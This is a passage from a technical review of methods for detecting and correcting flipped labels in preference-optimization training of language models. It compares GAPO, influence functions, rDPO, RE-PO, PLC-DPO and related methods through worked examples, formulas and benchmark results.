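| Median function, correct label | 25 | 0.96 | 160 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| Boiled egg, near-equal responses | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.62 |
| Spider, flipped label | 10 | −0.80 | 0 | −0.40 | 0.79 |

Agreement with the batch increases the gap and so reduces a pair's weight. The flipped pair gets the largest weight because it conflicts with the batch, so a step that lowers the average margin raises the flipped pair's margin. The hard but correct pair gets the smallest weight because its gradient is long and agrees with the batch. This weighting is the opposite of what you'd want if noisy pairs are the ones that conflict with the rest.

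Almost no pair conflicts with its batch. Cho and colleagues measured the alignment of 1,984 pairs in 31 batches, and 99.4 per cent of the values were positive, with a median of 0.084. These positive values are weak evidence that the pairs agree, because each pair is part of the average it is compared with. If the 64 gradients in a batch were equally long and perpendicular to one another, each would still have an alignment of $1/\sqrt{64}$, or 0.125. The gap may mostly reflect gradient size, because rankings by gradient size and by the first term of the gap had a correlation of 0.91.

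In a run with planted flips, the flipped pairs received somewhat smaller weights on average. The formula doesn't explain this, because for a fixed model and test step, reversing a label only changes the sign of the gap. The difference grew during the first epoch, so it probably comes from how training on the flipped labels changes the policy. Cho and colleagues don't report size, alignment and curvature separately for flipped and unflipped pairs, so it's unclear which is responsible.

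GAPO may also be robust simply because its weight depends on how far the margin falls and not on the margin itself. Under DPO or SimPO, a pair whose label the policy firmly contradicts gets nearly the maximum weight, and GAPO removes that extra weight. A run in which every pair had the same weight would show how much this contributes, but the paper doesn't include one.

### How much GAPO gains

For the main comparison, the open model Mistral-7B-Instruct was trained on UltraFeedback. AlpacaEval 2 measures the percentage of prompts on which an AI judge prefers the policy's answer to a fixed competitor's. The scores here are adjusted for the judge's preference for longer answers. GSM8K is a set of school math problems.

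| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 32.1 | 36.6 |
| Weighting by gradient size alone | 33.5 | 37.0 |
| SimPO with sharpness-aware minimization | 34.9 | 38.6 |
| GAPO | 35.7 | 40.3 |

Weighting by gradient size uses GAPO's weight formula but replaces the gap with the normalised length of the pair's margin gradient. It achieves less than half of GAPO's gain on AlpacaEval 2. Since the two methods rank pairs so similarly, the rest of GAPO's gain may come from alignment, curvature, or a different spread of weights.

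Sharpness-aware minimization is the stronger baseline. Like GAPO, it shifts the policy by a small step, but it trains with the gradient at the shifted position and doesn't weight pairs individually. GAPO's 35.7 comes from the random seed that Cho and colleagues used while developing the method. Three other seeds averaged 34.5, against 31.4 for SimPO. GAPO's advantage over SimPO is therefore solid, but its lead over sharpness-aware minimization is no larger than the differences between its own seeds.

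With 20 per cent of the training labels flipped, GAPO had a length-adjusted score of 27.8 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 25.1 for SimPO and 27.4 for Dr. DPO, a version of DPO designed for noisy labels. The flips lowered GAPO's score by 7.9 points and SimPO's by 7.0, so on this measure GAPO produced a better policy overall but did not make it less sensitive to wrong labels. Without the length adjustment, GAPO lost less than SimPO, 8.8 points compared with 10.2.

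Label flips that followed a pattern lowered GAPO's accuracy more than random flips did. In tests on HH-RLHF with a smaller model, GAPO ranked 66.8 per cent of test pairs correctly without planted flips and 64.9 per cent with 20 per cent random flips. When the flips instead favoured shorter responses, its accuracy fell to 58.3 per cent. That was still higher than DPO's 54.3 per cent and Dr. DPO's 49.2 per cent, but GAPO and DPO tied at 52.0 per cent when 40 per cent of pairs were flipped this way.

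Cho and colleagues also computed the gap once, before preference training, and used SimPO to train models on subsets of the data. The model trained on the 30 per cent of pairs with the lowest gap scored 13.8 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 12.8 for a random 30 per cent and 9.8 for the 30 per cent with the highest gap. Yet on held-out preference pairs, the model trained on the highest-gap pairs was slightly more accurate than the one trained on random pairs (61.8 against 61.0 per cent). It also moved furthest from its starting point, and half of its training steps had gradient norms above 100, while none did with the lowest-gap pairs. The gap seems to measure how strongly pairs push the policy more than whether their labels are right.

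A GAPO training step takes about twice as long as a SimPO step because it needs an additional gradient for the batch and an additional forward pass. Training SimPO for the same three hours, enough for a second epoch, raised its AlpacaEval 2 score only to 33.0.

### Are near-equal responses a source of unstable gradients?

A pair's gradient may also be irregular because its prompt is hard or its responses are close. Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, split the variance of the DPO gradient accordingly. Write $w=\sigma(-m)$ for a pair's weight and $g$ for the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability minus that of the rejected one. If $w$ and $g$ are roughly independent, then, leaving out constant factors,

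$$\mathrm{Var}[wg] \approx \mathbb{E}[w]^2\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(\mathrm{Var}[g]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\|g\|^2\big]\,\mathrm{Var}[w]$$

The trace, $\mathrm{Tr}$, sums the variances of all components of $g$. Li and colleagues attribute the first term mainly to complex prompts, for which the model's probabilities are unreliable. They attribute the second to near-equal responses, arguing that the margin then fluctuates around zero and the weight swings between values near 0 and 1.

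The second part of the argument is overstated. Flipped labels spread the weights much more than near-equal pairs do. If 80 per cent of pairs have a margin of 2 and the other 20 per cent are flipped and have a margin of −2, the weights are 0.12 and 0.88, with a standard deviation of 0.30. A weight is most sensitive to the margin when the margin is near zero, but margins between −0.5 and 0.5 only produce weights between 0.38 and 0.62, so the standard deviation for near-equal pairs can't exceed 0.12.

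To test the theory, Li and colleagues trained a DPO model on UltraFeedback for one epoch and sorted the pairs into a three-by-three grid by prompt complexity and the closeness of the two responses. They measured complexity by sampling ten responses to each prompt and computing how much their perplexity (how unexpected a text is to a language model) varied. They measured closeness by the difference between the two responses' quality scores from GPT-4. The variance of the gradient's length was 2.7 to 3.2 times as high for the most complex prompts as for the simplest, and it rose by a factor of 1.7 to 2.0 along the closeness axis.

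It is unclear which end of that other axis holds the near-equal pairs. The axis runs from "low" to "high" distinguishability, which the paper defines as the gap in quality. If the labels are taken literally, the variance was highest when one response was clearly better, which contradicts the theory. But elsewhere the paper numbers its difficulty levels so that a higher number means a closer pair. If the table follows that numbering, the results support the theory. Even then, prompt complexity mattered more than the closeness of the responses, so an unstable gradient would mainly be a sign of a hard question.

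The paper also doesn't make clear whether the variance is between pairs or over time for each pair, so it is little help for flagging individual pairs by how their gradients change. Li and colleagues use the grid to order the training data from easy to hard. On MT-Bench, where a judge scores conversations out of ten, 20 per cent label noise lowered the score of ordinary DPO by 0.47 points and that of a policy trained in this order by 0.30.

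### Learning the weights without clean labels

Qu and colleagues train a small network to set the weights instead of choosing a formula for them. They want weights that make training on noisy labels give the same result as ordinary training on clean ones. For example, if random flips have cut the share of labels favouring a response from 90 to 58 per cent, weighting the favourable labels 6.5 times as heavily as the others would restore the 90 per cent. Nobody knows the true preference or the noise rate of each pair, so the method needs another goal for setting the weights.

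That goal is consistency when a prompt is reworded. The program rewords each prompt by translating it into Chinese and back into English, which should keep the meaning. It takes a trial training step with the current weights. If the resulting policy prefers one of the two responses with at least 60 per cent confidence under the original prompt, it should prefer the same response under the reworded one. The gradient of this consistency loss is the direction $d$ in the two-forward-pass formula. When a pair's loss gradient aligns with $d$, training on that pair also makes the policy more consistent, so the network learns to give such pairs more weight.

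The gradients serve only to train the network, however. The network computes each pair's weight only from the pair's DPO margin, which determines its loss, and the sum of the two terms whose difference is that margin. Two pairs with the same margin and the same sum therefore always get the same weight, even if their gradients point in opposite directions.

Qu and colleagues tested the method with Llama-2-7B on summaries of Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) and on HH-RLHF. The table shows how often GPT-5.1 judged each policy's response better than ordinary DPO's, with ties counted as non-wins. The fixed weight is $\sigma(m)$, the probability the policy assigns to the recorded label. For the last column, they trained the same network with a small set of clean labels instead of the consistency goal.

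| Data and flips | Fixed weight | Learned without clean labels | Learned with clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 20% | 55.0% | 61.6% | 52.8% |
| TL;DR, 30% | 61.5% | 61.1% | 61.9% |
| TL;DR, 40% | 49.4% | 61.1% | 62.6% |
| HH-RLHF, 20% | 62.6% | 65.1% | 58.9% |
| HH-RLHF, 30% | 63.9% | 74.0% | 73.4% |
| HH-RLHF, 40% | 37.5% | 40.6% | 39.0% |

With 800 prompts, chance can shift each figure by about three points. Learning the weights clearly helped in three of the six cases, and in the other three the fixed weight did about as well. The network could tell flipped pairs from unflipped ones when few were flipped. With 20 per cent of the TL;DR labels flipped, it gave unflipped pairs an average weight of 0.72 and flipped ones 0.33. With 40 per cent of the HH-RLHF labels flipped, the averages were 0.52 and 0.50.

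Qu and colleagues suggest that the clean labels did not always help because a small clean set may not represent the whole dataset. The consistency objective also has a weakness, because it trains the policy to repeat its own answers. A policy that always prefers the longer response will still prefer it after the prompt is translated into Chinese and back. The method can therefore reward a bias shared across the labels, much as screening by loss does.

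### Comparing each pair with trusted pairs

Influence functions bring in pairs from outside the training data. They estimate how much the loss on a set of validation pairs would change if a training pair had slightly more weight:

$$I_i = -\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{val}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell_i$$

$L_{\text{val}}$ is the loss on the validation pairs, and a positive $I_i$ means the training pair increases this loss. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Its inverse reduces the contribution of directions in which the training loss curves steeply, because the model would move little in those directions. Computing $H^{-1}$ exactly is infeasible for a large model, so researchers approximate it or leave it out. Without it, the formula is the negative inner product of the two gradients.

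Zhang, Wang and colleagues sorted 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs by the inner product of their gradients with those of validation pairs, without normalising for gradient length. They then continued DPO training on each third separately. The third that agreed least with the validation pairs made the policy worse on test pairs, as expected. The policy overfitted to the third that agreed most, and the middle third gave the steadiest improvement. They explain that validation labels are also subjective, so close agreement with them isn't always good. An inner product also grows with the size of both gradients, so the top third probably includes the pairs with the longest gradients, whatever their labels.

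Their scores also overlapped with the loss. The DPO margin had a correlation of 0.67 with the inner product on one model. One would expect this if the margin is a running total of agreement and the validation pairs come from the same dataset as the training pairs. A substitute that needs less compute combines the margin with the loss under a second model, trained on the validation pairs. It selected 70 to 78 per cent of the same data. Training on the 50 to 64 per cent of pairs it selected raised win rates by an average of 13.58 per cent over training on all pairs.

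A smaller study, *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (Fein and Aranguiz-Dias, 2025), found little benefit from removing harmful pairs. It trained a reward model with one billion parameters on about 8,500 pairs of short summaries. Removing the 10 per cent of pairs with the worst influence improved accuracy by 1.5 per cent, which was not statistically significant. Gradient agreement without the Hessian was about as good as random selection at finding harmful pairs. It was better at finding helpful ones, since removing the 30 per cent it rated highest lowered the reward model's accuracy to chance. The study left out the original posts to save computation, so the reward model's input didn't show whether a summary was accurate, and some correct labels must have looked arbitrary from the summaries alone.

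The best evidence that gradients can reveal more than the loss comes from Min and colleagues. They took 15,000 helpfulness pairs from HH-RLHF and flipped 6.56 per cent of the labels, always in favour of the longer response, to imitate an annotator who mistakes length for quality. In a second experiment, they flipped 4.17 per cent in favour of the more sycophantic response, meaning the one that flatters or agrees with the user. They trained an eight-billion-parameter reward model on each set for four epochs and computed influence with an approximate Hessian. They chose validation pairs that opposed the bias. For length, these were 2,629 pairs in which annotators had preferred the shorter response, and for sycophancy, 171 pairs in which the less sycophantic response had won.

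The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen flipped pair gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen unflipped one, so guessing gives 0.5. Influence scores reached an AUC of 0.80 for length and 0.711 for sycophancy, while the other scores reached about 0.6. One of those other scores was the probability that the reward model gives to the recorded label, which ranks pairs exactly as the loss does. After four epochs, the model may have memorised many of the flips, so a loss recorded earlier in training might have done better.

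The result for length is less impressive than it looks. Every planted flip favours the longer response, so a rule that flags all pairs with a longer chosen response would catch them all. The chosen response was longer in 57 per cent of validation pairs. If the training data were similar before the flips, the rule would also flag about 61 per cent of the unflipped pairs, giving an AUC of about 0.7. Influence does better, but part of its score comes from the choice of validation pairs in which the shorter response won. No such simple rule exists for sycophancy, so the lower figure there may be more meaningful.

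Min and colleagues also applied the method to the original labels, without planted flips. People reviewed the 100 pairs with the most harmful influence scores on the length validation set, along with 100 random pairs. They judged 47 of the flagged labels wrong, 38 correct and 15 ties. Among the random pairs, they judged 13 wrong, 69 correct and 18 ties. Flagged labels were therefore wrong more than three times as often as random ones, though more than half of them weren't clear mistakes.

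Someone has to decide in advance which bias to look for. Fifty validation pairs were enough, but they had to resemble the training data. When Min and colleagues took the pairs from HelpSteer2, a different preference dataset, the AUC fell to 0.62, about the same as for the methods that don't use gradients.

Another experiment simulated two annotators, Alice and Bob, who used the same ratings of correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity but weighted them differently. Alice labelled 432 validation pairs and Bob 8,218 training pairs, and they agreed on about 73 per cent of labels. The experiment used influence to find which of Bob's labels most helped or harmed a reward model's performance on Alice's pairs. Adjusting Bob's weights based on those labels raised his agreement with Alice by 15.8 per cent. Bob had applied his own criteria without error, so the labels identified as harmful conflicted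 with Alice's priorities but were not mistakes by his own standards.

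## Should a flagged pair be dropped, down-weighted or reversed?

More than half of the labels that Min and colleagues' influence scores flagged most strongly weren't clear mistakes, so dropping, down-weighting or reversing flagged pairs will affect many correct labels too.

### What each action does to the gradient

The flipped spider pair and the correctly labelled median-function pair both have a margin of −2, so a method that uses only the loss must treat them alike. The table shows each pair's push, which is its signed weight in the gradient. A positive push moves the model towards the better response.

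| Action | Spider, flipped label | Median function, correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | −0.88 | +0.88 |
| Halve the weight | −0.44 | +0.44 |
| Drop | 0 | 0 |
| Reverse | +0.12 | −0.12 |

Dropping the flipped pair gives most of the benefit, because it removes a harmful push of 0.88. Reversing it adds a useful push of only 0.12, because the model already ranks "eight" above "six". Dropping the hard pair loses a useful push, and reversing it also trains the model in the wrong direction.

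That second mistake gets worse over time. Suppose the model learns from other pairs that working code matters, and would now score the correct median function 1 point above the faulty one. If the developer dropped the pair, it doesn't interfere with this learning, but if they reversed it permanently, its push against the correct function has grown from 0.12 to 0.73. When a reversal is right, as with the spider pair, the push fades as the model becomes more certain.

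If all flagged pairs had the same margin and mattered equally, reversing them would beat dropping them whenever more than half of the flags were right. A developer should require a good deal more than half, because a wrongly reversed pair works against later learning. Reversal also has the most effect where the flags are weakest. A reversed pair that had a margin of −0.5 gets a gradient weight of 0.38, three times that of a pair at −2, even though the smaller margin is much weaker evidence that the label is wrong.

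Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, ran simulations that allow a direct comparison. They fitted a linear preference model to data in which they flipped 5 or 10 per cent of the labels, all on pairs where one response was clearly better. The table gives the angle in radians between the learned and true preference directions, so lower is better.

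| Smallest true margin of a flipped pair | Dropping | Mostly down-weighting | Reversing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.112 | 0.111 | 0.112 |
| 2.5 | 0.108 | 0.106 | 0.113 |
| 3.5 | 0.095 | 0.092 | 0.089 |
| 4.5 | 0.087 | 0.087 | 0.082 |

In the third row, the error was 0.150 with ordinary training and 0.078 with training on the correct labels. All three actions recovered most of that difference. Reversal gained little over dropping, even under nearly ideal conditions in which 98 to 99 per cent of the labels it reversed were flips. When Luo and colleagues tuned their method on clean validation labels, it mostly down-weighted. They explain that reversing even a few correct labels does more harm than reversing a flip does good.

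Dropping flagged pairs can do harm when the labels are fine. In simulations with no deliberately flipped labels, the error in the fitted parameters was 0.72 with dropping and 0.16 with ordinary training. This error covers both the strength and the direction of the preferences. Dropping probably does worse because careful annotators still disagree on close pairs. If 55 per cent prefer one egg recipe and a filter removes the other 45 per cent of labels, a mild preference looks unanimous.

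### One noise rate for every pair

Two older methods avoid flagging altogether. Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, and robust DPO (rDPO), from Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that every label has the same probability $\epsilon$ of being flipped. Both combine the ordinary loss $\ell(m)$ with the reversed loss $\ell(-m)$:

$$\ell_{\text{cDPO}} = (1-\epsilon)\,\ell(m) + \epsilon\,\ell(-m), \qquad \ell_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\epsilon)\,\ell(m) - \epsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\epsilon}$$

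Differentiating shows that each changes every pair's weight by a constant. cDPO subtracts $\epsilon$ from it and rDPO adds $\epsilon/(1-2\epsilon)$. With a noise rate of 20 per cent, the pushes towards the recorded label are:

| Pair | Margin | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider, correct label | 2 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.45 |
| Spider, flipped label | −2 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 1.21 |
| Median function, correct label | −2 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 1.21 |

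rDPO pushes the flipped pair harder in the wrong direction than DPO does. It is right only on average. Among many spider-like pairs, 80 per cent push the right way with 0.45 and 20 per cent push the wrong way with 1.21, which leaves 0.12, exactly what DPO would do with clean labels. The averaging takes data. By Chowdhury and colleagues' bounds, rDPO needs about $1/(1-2\epsilon)^2$ times as many pairs as DPO on clean labels, or 25 times as many at 40 per cent noise. It also works only if the pairs share what they teach. A large model can memorise a flipped pair separately, and rDPO then keeps pushing with at least 0.33, however large the margin becomes.

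In Chowdhury and colleagues' own test, a small model wrote film reviews after training on preference pairs with 40 per cent of the labels flipped. rDPO scored 0.99, the same as training on clean labels, while DPO scored 0.88 and cDPO 0.83. rDPO's advantage mostly disappeared in other tests. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) reports win rates on HH-RLHF, also with 40 per cent flipped, of 79.6 per cent for DPO and 79.7 for both cDPO and rDPO over ten random seeds. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) found that cDPO ranked test pairs about as badly as DPO at that noise level, with 55.3 per cent correct against DPO's 55.2.

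### Estimating whether each label is correct

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, replace the single noise rate with a separate probability for every label. They use expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating something hidden, here whether each label is correct, and updating the model as if the estimates were true. If annotator $k$ labels correctly with probability $\eta_k$, the probability that a particular label is correct is

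$$q = \frac{\eta_k\,\sigma(m)}{\eta_k\,\sigma(m) + (1-\eta_k)\,\sigma(-m)}$$

The policy then trains on the ordinary loss with weight $q$ plus the reversed loss with weight $1-q$. The annotator's reliability $\eta_k$ moves towards the average $q$ of their labels, and these steps repeat for every batch.

Such a mixture pushes towards the recorded label with strength $q-\sigma(m)$. For an annotator with a reliability of 0.8 and a pair with a margin of −2, $q$ is 0.35 and the push is 0.23, compared with 0.88 in DPO. With a reliability of 0.6, the push falls to 0.05. The method therefore uses information about how the same person labelled other pairs, which the pair's own loss doesn't contain.

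With DPO, RE-PO down-weights suspect pairs and reverses only the labels of annotators whose estimated reliability is below one half. Above one half, $q$ is always larger than $\sigma(m)$, so the update shrinks towards zero but still favours the recorded label. Cao and colleagues write that a low $q$ flips the direction of training towards the true preference, but for DPO a low $q$ alone doesn't do this.

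One example in the RE-PO paper comes from a classification task. The prompt describes a Korean film and asks for only the number of the right category. Both responses begin with the correct number, 13. The chosen one then invents a long series of problems and answers, several of them wrong, while the rejected one adds a brief explanation. RE-PO gave this label a probability of 0.037 of being correct. At the reliability of 0.9 with which training starts, that corresponds to a margin of about −5.5 and reduces the pair's gradient weight from nearly 1 to 0.03. The label does look wrong, but the chosen response is also much longer, and a DPO margin adds up over tokens, so length may have contributed to the low probability. The same is true of the paper's other printed example, which has a probability of 0.011.

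RE-PO raised DPO's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 28.5 to 35.5 per cent with Mistral-7B and from 40.8 to 44.1 per cent with Llama-3-8B. These runs treated all labels as coming from one annotator, so $q$ depended only on the margin and a single learned noise rate. Mistral reached 35.5 per cent only with the best settings, and scored between 30.1 and 33.4 with other starting reliabilities or update speeds. On MultiPref, a dataset that identifies its 227 annotators, the gains were 3.0 points for Mistral and 4.4 for Llama.

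Cao and colleagues prove that the method recovers each annotator's reliability if the model's probabilities already match people's true preferences. They warn that a badly misaligned starting model could assign high confidence to wrong labels.

### How PLC-DPO combines the actions

PLC-DPO goes further and can reverse individual pairs. It treats each label as possibly clean, flipped or tied, where a tied pair has no clear winner. With the preset that *PLC-DPO* uses for its main results, a training step works as follows:

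1. The program computes every pair's DPO margin $m$ and updates a running mean and variance of the margins. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives a standardised margin $z$.
2. It gives the three states weights in proportion to $e^{z/0.55}$ for clean, $e^{-z/0.55}$ for flipped and $e^{-|z|/1.15}$ for tied, each multiplied by a fixed starting weight.
3. It uses these weights to mix three losses: the ordinary loss for clean, the reversed loss for flipped, and $\log(1+e^{|m|})$ for tied, which pulls the margin towards zero.
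4. It blends this mixture with the ordinary DPO loss. The mixture's share is zero for the first 7 per cent of training and later rises to at most 85 per cent. For each pair, the program multiplies that share by a confidence score, which is 0 when the three states have equal weights and 1 when one state has all the weight.

Suppose the flipped spider pair has a margin of −2, while the running mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.5, so $z$ is −2. The paper doesn't give the starting weights, but if they are equal, the probabilities are 99.5 per cent for the flipped state, 0.5 per cent for the tied state and 0.1 per cent for the clean state. The confidence score is 0.99, so the mixture makes up 84 per cent of the loss, and nearly all of the mixture is reversed loss. During the warm-up, the pair's push towards "six" is 0.88, as in DPO. Afterwards it is 0.16 − 0.12, or 0.04, so the pair has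 almost no effect at this margin.

The result depends on the size of the raw margins. If all margins were a quarter as large, $z$ would still be −2, but the spider pair's margin would be −0.5 and its push would be 0.16 − 0.38, or −0.22, which would reverse the pair. Margins this small are probably more typical, because these experiments used a low $\beta$ of 0.01. The median-function pair would get the same push at the same margin.

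The neutral loss, $\log(1+e^{|m|})$, is not fully neutral. It equals the ordinary loss when the margin $m$ is negative and the reversed loss when $m$ is positive. If the model contradicts the label of a pair in the tied state, that pair therefore trains exactly as in DPO.

Subtracting the mean also makes PLC-DPO treat some pairs as flipped even though their margins are positive, which means the policy's preference matches the label. With the same running mean of 1, a pair with a margin of 0.25 has a $z$ of −0.5. Under equal starting weights, the flipped state gets 70 per cent of the weight, and the pair's push falls from 0.44 to about −0.03. In runs with 5 to 30 per cent planted flips, the flipped state had the largest weight for 26 to 50 per cent of pairs, so PLC-DPO treated many pairs as flipped that the researchers had not flipped.

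### PLC-DPO's results

*PLC-DPO* compares versions of the method on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to see which parts matter. The figures are average win rates against ordinary DPO, so 50 means no improvement.

| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Full method | 58.97 |
| Without the tied state | 57.56 |
| Without standardised margins | 57.52 |
| Down-weighting only | 53.42 |
| Without the flipped state | 51.62 |
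| Without warm-up and confidence score | 48.93 |

Removing the flipped state lowers the score by 7.35 points. The two remaining states, clean and tied, then both use the ordinary loss, so every contradicted pair trains at full strength. A better comparison for reversal is the version that only down-weights, which scored 5.55 points lower than the full method. No version drops pairs, so these results don't show what would happen if the method dropped suspect pairs instead.

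The last row shows how much damage uncontrolled correction can do. Most of the protection against this damage may come from the confidence score, since a 7B model trained with no warm-up still beat DPO 57.9 per cent of the time. Without the score, a pair with an average margin would count as about equally clean, flipped and tied, and training would mostly reduce its margin.

These averages cover the four of the seven evaluation sets where the parts of the method showed the clearest effects. Over all seven, the full method averaged 54.2 and lost to DPO on MT-Bench and HH-RLHF.

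The main test with planted flips used the 80 prompts of the Vicuna benchmark and compared each policy with DPO trained on the original labels:

| Method | 5% flips | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rDPO | 49.4 | 46.9 | 35.0 | 26.9 |
| RE-PO | 46.9 | 48.1 | 40.6 | 38.8 |
| ROPO | 55.6 | 55.0 | 65.0 | 56.9 |
| PLC-DPO | 66.9 | 65.6 | 71.3 | 61.9 |

With 80 prompts, chance can shift a win rate by about 11 points in either direction. This may be why PLC-DPO appears to do best when 20 per cent of the labels are flipped. Its lead over rDPO and RE-PO is too large to be due to chance, but its lead over ROPO at any single noise rate may not be.

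A reward model judged nearly all of these comparisons, so a policy could win by matching that model's biases. As a check, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a commercial language model, judged a smaller set of responses from the seven-billion-parameter policies. On the Vicuna prompts, Claude also chose PLC-DPO over DPO more often than not, but its rate was 61 per cent, compared with the reward model's 77 per cent. On 200 prompts from AlpacaEval 2, PLC-DPO scored 56.75 per cent and ROPO 56.50 per cent with Claude as the judge.

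### Gentler corrections

*CompassDPO* (2026), which called its method wDPO in an earlier version, limits how far a correction can go with two controls based on the DPO margin. After a warm-up, the method modifies the loss of a limited number of pairs to weaken updates that conflict with the direction training has taken. It also compresses unusually high losses without cutting them off. For example, if only a fifth of the loss beyond 1.5 counted, a loss of 2.13 would become 1.63 and the pair's push would fall from 0.88 to 0.18. A hard pair would keep some influence, but no more than a flipped pair with the same loss. In tests on PKU-SafeRLHF with four base models, the method did better than DPO and its common variants, especially with planted flips.

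The strongest evidence that reversal is unnecessary comes from Luo and colleagues, who reran PLC-DPO with its own code and data recipe. Their method, RW-DPO, gives each pair a reliability weight, where 1 means keep, ½ means ignore and 0 means reverse. Pairs that the policy accepts or only mildly contradicts stay at exactly 1. In the language-model runs, they chose settings that keep every weight above ½, so the method never reversed a label. A reward model compared each policy's answers to 2,000 prompts with those of DPO trained on clean labels:

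| Method | No planted flips | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| cDPO, given the true noise rate | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| rDPO, given the true noise rate | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

RW-DPO matched PLC-DPO using only down-weighting. At most half of the pairs it down-weighted had been deliberately flipped, so by the break-even rule above, reversing them all would probably have done more harm than dropping them.

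PLC-DPO's steady win rate doesn't show that it repaired the labels either. When 10, 20 or 30 per cent of pairs were flipped, the flipped pairs received that same percentage of its total correction, as they would if it corrected pairs at random. Luo and colleagues computed this from the final policy, which may have memorised some flips by then, and *PLC-DPO* reports better targeting with a larger model. But both methods also beat ordinary DPO when no flips had been planted. With planted flips, both ranked clean held-out pairs less accurately than ordinary DPO (62 to 63 per cent against 65), while cDPO had the highest accuracy and the lowest win rates. Part of the gain in win rate must therefore come from an effect other than label repair that the judge rewards in the policy's answers.

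The win rates also held steady under planted flips only after two epochs of training. After one epoch, flipping 30 per cent of the pairs lowered PLC-DPO's win rate against the same two-epoch reference from 48.5 to 32.6 per cent, and RW-DPO's from 48.8 to 31.6 per cent. Both still beat ordinary DPO.

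## How accurately do these signals find wrong labels?

Reversing flagged labels helps only if well over half of the flags are right, and even dropping the flagged pairs removes good data when many flags are wrong. Researchers who deliberately reverse some labels before training can count the wrong flags, because they know which labels they changed.

### The published figures

Zhang and colleagues reversed 40 per cent of the labels in a dataset, trained reward models on it, and flagged the 40 per cent of pairs with the highest loss. Under CRM, in which two models choose each other's training pairs, 83 per cent of the flagged pairs were flips (pairs with reversed labels), compared with 78 per cent under a standard reward model and an expected 40 per cent if pairs were picked at random. Each figure is both the precision (the share of flagged pairs that are flips) and the recall (the share of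 all flips that are flagged), because the number of flagged pairs equals the number of flips.

These figures describe the finished models. During training at this noise level, CRM dropped only 30 per cent of each batch, and early on it chose which pairs to drop using models that had learned much less. CRM's five-point lead is also small compared with the standard model's 38-point lead over chance, so most of the detection comes from the loss itself.

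GAPO, which gives less weight to pairs whose margins fall sharply when the policy shifts slightly, is a much weaker detector. Cho and colleagues flipped 20 per cent of the labels at random and followed 2,000 pairs through the first epoch. At the end of the epoch, 30.1 per cent of pairs in the lowest-weighted fifth had flipped labels, compared with 16.9 per cent in the highest-weighted fifth. The rate among the remaining pairs must have been about 17.7 per cent, so above the lowest fifth the weight is almost no help in identifying flipped labels. Cho and colleagues warn against treating the weight as a noise classifier.

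*PLC-DPO* reports AUROC, the same measure as the AUC that Min and colleagues used for their influence scores. Random guessing scores 0.5, and the measure does not depend on a threshold or on how common flips are. With 20 per cent of labels flipped at random, the weight that PLC-DPO gives to its "flipped" state had an AUROC of 0.731. This weight averaged 0.47 on the flipped pairs and 0.20 on the others. The AUROC was almost the same, 0.734, when corrections started 30 per cent of the way through training instead of 7 per cent.

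Precision at 40 per cent noise can't be compared directly with precision at 20 per cent noise or with an AUROC, so the last column of the table gives each score's precision if 20 per cent of pairs were flipped and a developer flagged the most suspicious fifth. The GAPO figure was measured, and the rest are estimates that assume the scores of flipped and unflipped pairs follow bell curves of equal width.

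| Score | Planted flips | Reported result | Precision at 20% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss under CRM | 40%, random | 83% precision | 74% |
| Loss under a standard reward model | 40%, random | 78% precision | 67% |
| Influence, length | 6.56%, favouring longer responses | AUROC 0.80 | 51% |
| PLC-DPO's "flipped" weight | 20%, random | AUROC 0.731 | 42% |
| Influence, sycophancy | 4.17%, favouring flattery | AUROC 0.711 | 40% |
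| GAPO's weight | 20%, random | 30.1% precision | 30% |

The order may reflect the datasets as much as the methods. Zhang and colleagues don't name the dataset behind their two figures, but it was probably an easy one. A model that separates flips from correct labels this well should prefer the originally chosen response in more than 80 per cent of pairs. After training with 40 per cent flips, CRM did so in only 64.1 per cent of held-out pairs on UltraFeedback and 61.1 per cent on HH-RLHF. The paper refers readers to an appendix about Skywork-Reward, a curated set of 80,000 high-quality pairs, and the difference would make sense if the figures came from that set. If CRM ranked UltraFeedback's training pairs no better than the held-out ones, flagging every pair with a negative margin would give a precision of only 54 per cent.

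### The same detector at a lower noise rate

Suppose 400 of 1,000 pairs are flips. With CRM's 83 per cent precision and recall, a filter catches 332 flips, misses 68 and discards 68 correct pairs. Its hit rate $h$ is 332 out of 400, or 83 per cent, and its false-alarm rate $f$ is 68 out of 600, or 11.3 per cent. If a share $\epsilon$ of the labels is wrong, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\epsilon h}{\epsilon h + (1-\epsilon) f}$$

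The table keeps both rates fixed and changes only the noise rate:

| Noise rate | Flips caught | Flips missed | Correct pairs discarded | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 332 | 68 | 68 | 83% |
| 20% | 166 | 34 | 91 | 65% |
| 10% | 83 | 17 | 102 | 45% |
| 5% | 42 | 8 | 108 | 28% |

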